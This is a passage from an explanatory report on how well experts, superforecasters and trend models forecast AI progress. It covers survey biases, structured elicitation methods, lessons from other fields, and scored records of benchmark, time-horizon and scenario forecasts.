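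LEAP is better suited to measuring changes of mind because the same people answer again. In 2025 and again nine months later, panelists rated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. This suggests much steadier opinions than the 13-year jump does, though a coarse scale with a top level also leaves less room to move.

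Some answers have stayed the same across surveys. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median AI Impacts respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of machines mastering every task, and an 80% chance that it would do so within 30 years. The government in the example cares about a similar question, since AI that does AI research is the usual reason to expect such a speed-up. Stable answers are reassuring only if people have kept checking them against new evidence, and identical round numbers over seven eventful years could equally mean that most respondents had none.

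### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

A 15% response rate can distort a survey's results if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Critics of the AI Impacts surveys usually suspect that worried researchers are keener to take part. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers probably respond more often, and that some people avoid the surveys because they dislike the topic. But her invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as everyone else. This makes it very hard to argue that a motivated minority produced the 5% figure.

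It is weaker evidence about dates, where the measured bias goes the other way. Researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, and they expected machines to master every task 11 years earlier than the others. A representative sample would therefore have given a somewhat earlier date. A more serious gap is that the survey doesn't invite AI company staff who don't publish at the six venues, some of whom have seen models that the public has not. LEAP includes company staff, but at its launch only 20 of its experts worked at the five companies that the institute counted as leading.

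These people also have a financial interest in the subject. An AI company can raise more money if investors expect rapid progress, and many of its employees own shares. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during the presidential term that was about to begin, about two decades before the median date given by LEAP's experts. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found a similar divide among 25 researchers interviewed in August and September 2025. Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those in leading AI companies, although 20 of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks.

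Financial interest could explain the divide, but company researchers may also know more, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to join the companies. Each explanation would produce the same pattern, and 25 interviews can't distinguish between them. The first three waves of LEAP showed almost no divide. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. But most of LEAP's industry members work outside the leading companies, so this test could easily miss an effect among the people with the most at stake.

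Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose futures they predict. Independent forecasters would have less access to the best evidence, though, because the companies hold much of it. Independence also can't remove most of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. A company's interest is therefore a good reason to check its forecasts against outside evidence, but not to add ten years to them.

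### Misjudging one's own work

Experts can be wrong even about things they see every day. In METR's 2025 trial, for example, AI tools slowed down developers who believed they had sped up. The 16 developers had worked for years on the large open-source projects used in the trial. They supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI tools for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers thought afterwards that it had cut their working time by 20%. Beforehand, they had expected it to save 24%. Economists and machine learning researchers asked by METR were even further off, predicting savings of just under 40%.

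METR began a larger trial later in 2025, and in February 2026 it reported that developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks where AI helped them most. This selection made the measurement unreliable, and it can do the same to a survey.

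The developers in the first trial had just done the work themselves, knew the projects well, and had no obvious reason to overstate the tools' benefits, yet their estimates were off by a factor of about 1.5. The next error may not be in the same direction. Anyone who asks researchers how much AI speeds them up, as Anthropic has asked its own staff, should expect errors of this size unless somebody also times the work.

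In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable. The most common category was computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field. They may overrate the difficulty of work they know well. But their answer is also defensible, since researchers may have work for as long as anything else remains to be automated.

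### Structured elicitation

Structured elicitation is meant to reduce these errors by controlling how experts arrive at their numbers. The oldest well-known procedure is Delphi, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s and 1960s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A coordinator then sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts may revise their answers. The process repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers settle. Anonymity prevents a famous or forceful member from dominating and lets people change their minds without embarrassment.

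In 1963, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early Delphi exercise in which they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after five rounds they ranged from 167 to 360. This convergence doesn't show that the true number was in the final range. People in a Delphi exercise may move towards the group because the others have better arguments, or only because they don't like being the outlier.

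In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts talk to each other but still answer separately. They first investigate the question on their own and give private estimates. A facilitator shows them the anonymous results, and they discuss the evidence and what the question means. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these, usually by taking a simple average. The experts don't have to reach consensus. Some models of AI risk use IDEA estimates for steps with little data.

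For a quantity such as a date or a time horizon, IDEA asks each expert four things in a fixed order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, the best guess, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies between the lowest and the highest. Thinking about both extremes first makes it harder to settle on one number and then build a narrow range around it. The last question lets the facilitator put everybody's range on the same footing. If L is the lowest value, U the highest, B the best guess and C the stated confidence, the range for 80% confidence runs from

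B − (B − L) × 0.8/C to B + (U − B) × 0.8/C

Suppose an expert's best guess for a time horizon is 40 hours, with a lowest value of 20 and a highest of 100, and the expert is 60% confident that the true value lies in that range. Stretching both sides in proportion gives an 80% range of about 13 to 120 hours. This method is crude, but without it one person's 60% range would be compared with another's 95% range as if they were equivalent. For the probability of a single event, the protocol normally asks only for the lowest value, highest value and best guess, not for a confidence level.

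These procedures work best against misunderstandings and overconfidence. A facilitator who saw 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation could show both dates to the same experts and ask them to explain the difference. The facilitator could also show each expert the full curve that their answers imply, which the AI Impacts respondents never saw. A discussion would probably also have exposed the confusion between vote shares and probabilities, since panelists could have asked what their answers would stand for. The experts' final answers would at least be consistent, and all of the experts would have understood the question in the same way.

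Consistency wouldn't show that 2047 was closer to the truth than 2116. The procedures also do little about selection or financial interest. If an organiser invites only company staff, or only their critics, discussion may leave everyone more confident in the views they already shared. Discussion takes hours of each expert's time, so a typical panel has a dozen or two members, and the choice of members matters more than in a survey of 2,778 people. The procedures can't supply feedback that the experts never had, either. Sixteen developers comparing notes in early 2025 would probably have agreed that AI was saving them time, and it took a randomised trial that timed their work to show that it wasn't.

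## Experts and statistical models in other fields

Forecasters have only a few years of scored predictions about AI, but researchers have been comparing experts with statistical formulas since the 1920s, starting with predictions of which prisoners would break parole. In most of these comparisons, the formula did at least as well as the experts. The exceptions are useful for forecasting AI because they suggest what experts need to know to outperform a formula.

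### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by simple formulas with those of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, on outcomes such as academic success and violent behaviour. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had but were more accurate in almost every case, as Kahneman and Klein (2009) recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*.

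In 2000, William Grove and colleagues collected 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, slightly less than half, and the clinicians did better in 8, or one in 17. The other 65 showed no difference.

One reason is that people are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality test results whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula to imitate each clinician by estimating how much weight that person gave each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas almost always beat the clinicians they imitated. They contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, so the advantage must have come from applying the same weights every time.

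Recht (2025) argues that formulas win almost by definition in the kind of problem Meehl studied, which has few possible outcomes, machine-readable data and a score averaged over many cases. A formula fitted to minimise average error is hard to beat on average error. Predicting next year's scores on dozens of AI benchmarks is fairly close to this setting, but predicting when AI systems will do AI research without human help is much further from it, because that will happen at most once.

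### Political experts

Philip Tetlock asked political experts questions that are closer to the ones governments ask about AI. He collected predictions for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), by Tetlock and colleagues, reports a total of about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. In *Expert Political judgment*, Collins describes a typical question, which was whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. The experts divided ten points among the three outcomes according to how likely they thought each was.

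The University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* reports that the experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than simple extrapolation. More sophisticated statistical models beat them by a much larger margin. The experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers on long-term political forecasts.

Experts with a high media profile tended to make worse forecasts than their lesser-known colleagues. "Hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, also tended to do worse than "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts within their own field. A government seeking advice on AI should therefore be wary of choosing people because they are famous for a single theory of where AI is heading.

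Later tournaments had better results, but their questions were about the near future. Superforecasters earned their reputation in a contest that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions concerned events more than a month but less than a year away. Forecasts about AI in 2050 concern events more than 20 times as far away.

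### When to trust intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied people with excellent intuition, such as the commanders of firefighting crews. They expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular, with reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice in it, with quick, clear feedback.

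Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can recognise a life-threatening infection before the blood test comes back positive, although at first they can't explain how. They have seen many sick infants, and they soon find out whether they were right. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Experienced firefighters can fail the second when they enter a skyscraper with a kind of structural damage they have never seen. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence doesn't help tell these cases apart, because unskilled intuitions can feel just as convincing.

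Forecasts of AI progress partly meet the first condition. Measured capabilities have risen fairly steadily for years, although the pace changed in 2024. But a formula can extend a steady trend, so experts need other cues to add something. Company staff who see how an unfinished model is performing may have such cues for the next release. Over longer periods, the environment becomes less regular, especially if AI systems take over more of the research that produces the trend.

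Whether experts get enough practice depends on how far ahead they forecast. New AI models come out every few months, so someone who regularly writes down predictions about the next one can learn from the results. Most AI researchers don't do this. They get quick feedback on whether their experiments work, but almost none on their forecasts for the 2040s. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm in most professions. A financial analyst, for example, may be good at predicting whether a company will succeed but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. People also find it hard to see where their own expertise ends.

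Intuition is much less reliable for AI catastrophes. They may have regular causes, but nobody has observed one, so nobody could have learned which warning signs come first. The outcome also depends on how governments, companies and the public respond, and Kahneman and Klein consider large-scale history too complex to forecast. They may overstate this, since extrapolation beat Tetlock's experts, which would have been impossible if the past were useless as a guide. But while a forecaster could extrapolate economic growth or the survival of a government from earlier years, there are no earlier AI catastrophes to extrapolate from.

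The second condition fails almost completely. Suppose one expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% on the first estimate and 99% on the second, so ten such years would barely help show which expert was right. Smaller accidents provide some feedback, but only if they resemble the catastrophe being forecast.

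Feedback could even mislead, because if a warning leads to precautions that work, whoever gave it will seem to have been wrong. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with misleading feedback "wicked". His example is an early twentieth-century doctor who predicted which patients would develop typhoid and then felt their tongues to check. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

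None of this makes a catastrophe unlikely. If intuition is the only support for an estimate, a confident 0.1% deserves as little trust as a confident 50%. Experts can also give arguments for their estimates, which other people can check even if the expert has had no practice.

### Energy costs

Researchers have directly compared experts with trends in forecasts of what energy technologies will cost. The trends usually follow one of two rules. Wright's law, from 1936, links cost to experience:

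C = C₀ × (x/x₀)^(−b)

Here x is the total amount produced so far, C₀ is the cost when that total was x₀, and b sets how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of total production cuts the cost by the same percentage. The second rule is a generalised Moore's law, under which the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, however much people produce. If total production grows exponentially, the two rules give the same forecast. Extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizon with a constant doubling time is a forecast of the second type, since it depends only on the date.

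Wright's law and Moore's law both have a good record. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six such rules on 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past year with only the data available then. Wright's law was the most accurate, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared four versions of these rules with experts' forecasts for six energy technologies. They generated forecasts from various starting years, at most ten years ahead, and checked them against actual costs in 2019. The trend models' median forecast was closer for five of the six technologies. Their 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges also contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges. The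 experts' ranges were generally narrower, so some of their failures came from overconfidence.

Both methods were too pessimistic. For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts were above the actual cost, probably because policies and markets changed the whole energy sector in ways that the experts had not anticipated and the earlier data did not reflect. Batteries are a more striking example. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks, which put battery prices at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a level the market reached in 2024.

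The comparison by Meng and colleagues covers only six technologies from one sector, and the same changes affected several of them. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by the Italian climate research centre CMCC, they caution against concluding that trend models are better in most cases. It is also unclear whether AI forecasts will err in the same direction. METR's 2025 extrapolation of the time horizon has been too slow so far, but one trend over a year and a half is weak evidence.

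Experts may do better when the question is about something they know directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and others published in 2024 for technologies too new to have a trend. They asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components were and how much customisation each one needed. They used data from older technologies to convert the ratings into a rate of cost reduction. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83–100% of the actual costs.

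### COVID-19

People did better against statistical models in the pandemic. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) collected weekly forecasts of cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, from October 2020 to March 2021. Of the 32 participants, 17 described themselves as experts in forecasting or epidemiology. The median forecast combined only six people's answers.

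The researchers compared this crowd with two models of their own and with a combination of other groups' models, about five on average. The renewal model assumed that each infected person would keep infecting the same number of others, which roughly extends the latest exponential trend. The convolution model predicted deaths from earlier cases. The scores below measure error two weeks ahead relative to the combined models, so a score below 1 means a smaller error than theirs. The error depends on both the forecast's distance from the true value and the width of its range.

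| Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Other groups' models, combined | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Convolution model | not used | 1.22 |

Cases depend on lockdowns, testing rules and public behaviour, which are hard to put into a model but which people can read about in the news. Deaths two weeks ahead depend mostly on infections that have already happened, so a model that calculates the delay between infection and death has an advantage. This may explain why the crowd beat the models on cases but lost on deaths. But the crowd's forecast also had an advantage over either single model because it averaged several people's forecasts. Bosse and colleagues also warn against generalising from so few participants.

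Neither the crowd nor the models predicted the turning point in November 2020, when German cases stopped rising. The renewal model overshot the most, while the crowd adapted fastest, possibly because its members knew about the partial lockdown that Germany had announced on 2 November. Human judgement was therefore more useful for recognising the change in trend than for predicting it. Similarly, if AI progress suddenly slowed or sped up, the most a government could expect might be that experts recognise the change before it is clear in the data, even if they did not predict it.

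The crowd was also badly overconfident. Its 90% ranges for cases contained the true number only 55% of the time two weeks ahead, and only 38% of the time four weeks ahead. The crowd's ranges hardly widened as it forecast further ahead, while the renewal model's widened rapidly.

Familiarity with the thing being predicted also seems to matter. An earlier study by Farrow and others, which Bosse and colleagues cite, found that people could beat computer models at predicting two American flu seasons. They did slightly worse than the models on an outbreak of chikungunya, a disease that had hardly appeared in the Americas before. This fits the requirement that forecasters have practice, and most of the AI developments that governments worry about also have little precedent.

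### Adding judgement to a model

Forecasters can combine expert judgement with a model. Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch studied five business forecasting problems in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition: 50% Model + 50% Manager* (1990). The combination beat both the model and the manager every time. On average, it explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two alone, a 16% improvement (from roughly 56% to 65%).

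Equal weights work well when the two forecasts are about equally good and have different errors. The COVID-19 results suggest that how well they work depends on the question. Adding the crowd and the renewal model to the other groups' models cut the error score for cases by 10% two weeks ahead, but raised it by 1% for deaths.

Companies more often let an employee change the computer's forecast. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts of product demand from four companies. A program made the first forecast, and planners adjusted it for exceptional circumstances. The adjustments improved average accuracy at three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Planners probably made large changes when they had definite news, such as a coming promotion,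 and small ones when the number just looked wrong to them.

Upward adjustments were also much less likely than downward ones to improve the forecast, and were more often in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to a general bias towards optimism. AI forecasts could be biased in either direction. A company that sells AI may be tempted to adjust a capability trend upwards, and someone whose profession AI threatens may be tempted to adjust it downwards.

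Economic forecasters have had similar results. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared the forecasts of four prominent forecasters, who used judgement to adjust their models' output, with those of three models run without adjustment. The adjusted forecasts tended to be more accurate, with important exceptions. When adjusted and unadjusted forecasts came from the same model, adjustment also improved accuracy more often than not.

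### The broken leg

Meehl knew that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. He imagined one that predicts, with high probability, that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If we learn that the professor has just broken a leg, we should ignore the formula. It doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data, but we know that someone who has just broken a leg is unlikely to go out that evening.

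The example works because the fact is easy to verify, lies outside the formula's data and has an obvious, large effect on the outcome. Most reasons for overruling a formula are weaker. A clinician may notice that a patient seems unusually determined to recover, but determination is hard to measure and may have little effect.

People find too many broken legs because every case has unusual features, and it is easy to build a convincing story around them. Kahneman experienced this as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training. He felt he had got to know each one and could tell how well they would do. Feedback from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

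Even a fairly careful expert can reduce accuracy by overruling a good formula. Suppose a formula correctly answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions. An expert corrects five of its ten mistakes but also mistakes ordinary cases for exceptions and wrongly changes nine of the 90 correct answers, or one in ten. Accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. The more accurate the formula is, the fewer wrong changes it takes to cancel out the expert's corrections.

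In AI forecasting, a real broken leg might be a law that halts large training runs or a war that cuts off the supply of advanced chips. Evidence from inside a company that AI already does much of the research could also qualify, if outsiders could check it. A single impressive new model usually doesn't qualify, because the trend already consists of such models. Cotra raised her forecast for 2026 after one such model, and her second forecast has so far looked worse than her first.

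### How far the record applies to AI

The long record of formulas beating experts doesn't automatically support extrapolating AI trends. Kahneman and Klein list several requirements for using a formula in place of judgement, including a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases and little chance that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. Credit scoring meets these requirements because a bank has thousands of past loans and soon learns which borrowers default. The time horizon is a usable measure, but forecasters have only one history to learn from. Conditions are also likely to change if AI systems speed up AI research.

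For a measured capability over the next year, the evidence still favours starting from the trend. A forecaster should then adjust the forecast only for a specific reason that others can check, and should use a wider range than feels natural. The energy study looked no more than ten years ahead and the COVID-19 study only four weeks, so neither shows that a trend will remain better than experts for several decades. Tetlock's results do cast doubt on long-range expert forecasts, but the extrapolations that beat his experts were about politics and economics, where technology had not transformed the system being forecast.

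The record is even less helpful for AI catastrophe, which has no series to extrapolate and no experts who have practised forecasting it. Sievert could use the histories of older technologies to turn experts' ratings into forecasts. AI experts could also rate things they know well, such as how easily a system's overseers can detect its mistakes, but nobody has such histories for AI catastrophe, so turning the ratings into a probability would also require judgement.

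## The scored record of AI forecasts

Most forecasts of AI capabilities in recent years have underestimated progress, and superforecasters have underestimated it more than AI experts have. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) compared the two groups directly. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts on 172 questions, on subjects from AI to nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of these questions had known answers.

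### Benchmark scores

The table shows the probability that each XPT group assigned to AI results that later occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
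| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' average squared error is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. That comparison is a little unfair, because all four events happened and few people would give 50% to an unusually high benchmark score. The experts' forecasts were clearly better than the superforecasters', but neither group expected what happened.

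Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. Climate technology helps explain why the experts' advantage disappeared. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. The experts' greater optimism about technology helped them on AI and hurt them on climate, so these results don't support correcting AI forecasts with a general rule that people underestimate new technology.

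Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extrapolation. This fits the record from other fields, but it supports extrapolating AI trends less strongly than it seems to. The algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have been badly wrong on the four results in the table.

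Earlier benchmark forecasts had also been too low. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a forecasting platform. Its forecasters predicted a best MATH score of 12.7% in mid-2022, but the actual figure was 50.3%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored the next round, including his own forecasts. He ranked himself about level with the crowd on Metaculus, another platform, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and Hypermind's forecasters. Two benchmarks are weak evidence for a ranking, and Metaculus has done worse on other questions. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored 69 of its AI questions and found that the crowd only narrowly beat chance.

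Some of the superforecasters' error came from missing recent news. In the first stage of the XPT, they were 95% confident that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva, which had just raised the record from 7% to 50%. The record reached 69.6% by mid-2023. The superforecasters raised their estimates later in the tournament, so a briefing on current results might have narrowed the gap between them and the experts.

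People who followed AI closely did much better on forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest. They were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The starting scores below include o3, a model that OpenAI had just announced.

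| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. So even a crowd with no special access to the companies does not always underestimate AI. The few dozen people who explained their Cybench forecasts often mistakenly argued that the test was hard without extending the existing trend in scores.

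### Returning to the older slope

LEAP's panelists were much further off on two benchmarks that they forecast in 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), one of the panelists, compares 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI systems scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public. The best score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

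Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has a reason to favour the conclusion that sceptics were wrong. But he also says his own forecasts were too slow, and gives two reasons. He placed many of them halfway between the faster trend since 2024 and the older, slower one, because he could not tell which would continue. He also underrated early gains on benchmarks, which look small on a plain percentage scale.

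LEAP's forecasts of the time horizon show the first mistake clearly. When the panel's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

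The experts forecast a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, or 1.18 doublings, with 8.4 months left in the year. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, almost exactly the rate METR first reported in 2025, but METR's data for models since 2024 already showed a doubling time of three to four months. Todd's forecast of six hours implies a doubling time of 4.2 months. METR's November figure of 27 hours is for 50% success, and if the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, it is now between 4.5 and 7 hours. Todd's forecast therefore looks about right, though the new tasks make the comparison rough.

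The panel's longer-range forecasts implied even slower progress. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI systems would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster chose 2028. If the experts meant the middle of 2030, they were forecasting a doubling time of about 21 months, three times as long as the older trend. The horizon is 4.5 hours today, and even on the older trend it would reach eight hours by about May 2027. No extrapolation of METR's data produces the 2030 date, though someone could defend it by expecting a particular obstacle, such as a shortage of computing power.

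Extrapolation can also go wrong when forecasters choose a reasonable starting point. Suppose that at the end of 2025 someone had extended the year's progress on FrontierMath in log-odds to forecast the score at the end of 2026. Measuring the rise to 40.7% from o3's score of 24%, they would have forecast about 60%. Measuring it from 2%, the record just before o3, they would have forecast 96%. The result of 94% in September 2026 was closer to the second forecast, but a careful forecaster could have made either at the time.

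### Open problems in mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd reports that in the 2024 survey by AI Impacts, researchers' median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, AI took less than two years to do what the median researcher expected to take three decades.

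LEAP's experts were closer, but still underestimated the pace of progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave 7% by December 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

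One event can't refute a forecast of 10%. The 2054 date was a median, and many of the researchers behind it must have allowed some chance of a much earlier solution. But forecasters had already erred in the same direction on the Olympiad result, so bad luck is a less convincing explanation than it would be for a single miss.

Todd attributes his error to expecting a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new insights. That was sensible, and no benchmark trend could have tested it in advance. In forecasts of automated AI research, people now argue similarly that systems which excel at checkable tasks may remain poor at choosing what to investigate. The mathematics results weaken this argument but don't refute it, because a computer can check a proof far more easily than it can check whether a research programme was worth starting.

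### Company leaders and *AI 2027*

Most of LEAP's forecasts were far below the predictions of AI company leaders, who have so far been closer on capabilities. Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic. In his view, someone who assumed that what the leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

The same people look much worse when scored on their deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by September was a success. Two of the failures were predictions for 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would write 90% of code, and Elon Musk said it would be smarter than any human. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample. The scoring also treats an event that comes a few months late the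 same as one that comes decades late. At Anthropic, AI wrote over 80% of approved code by May 2026, so Amodei's prediction looks early for his own company rather than absurd.

Todd's correction works for short forecasts, but a government shouldn't assume that it works for long ones. Applied in proportion to a five-year prediction, it would give a range of five to 15 years, which is too wide for deciding when to legislate.

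*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) allows a more detailed test. It describes a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. They included numbers in the scenario so that they could check it afterwards, and two of them did. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each quantity was moving with its pace in the scenario. They estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

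Accuracy varied a lot between predictions. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the intended forecast, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the authors had published by mistake. Counting every prediction separately gave an overall mean of 75%, while averaging within categories first gave the lower figure that Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred.

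By August their group had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Part of the increase may come from dropping old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had risen more slowly than predicted. Some of the scenario's political events had also not happened, such as China merging its leading AI projects. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would become so useful for coding in mid-2027 that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using it. At 60%, this would happen in early 2028.

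The comparison changed again in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a result they called very unexpected. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress among them, had given only a 50% chance that AI would surpass the best human researchers before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is a large change to base on one estimate. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence.

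### Revenue, jobs and public concern

Cautious forecasts did better on AI's effects outside AI companies. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The 421 people in the AI Digest survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as their country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. The biggest error in *AI 2027* was also in its forecast of public attention, though its authors suspect that they chose a poor measure of it.

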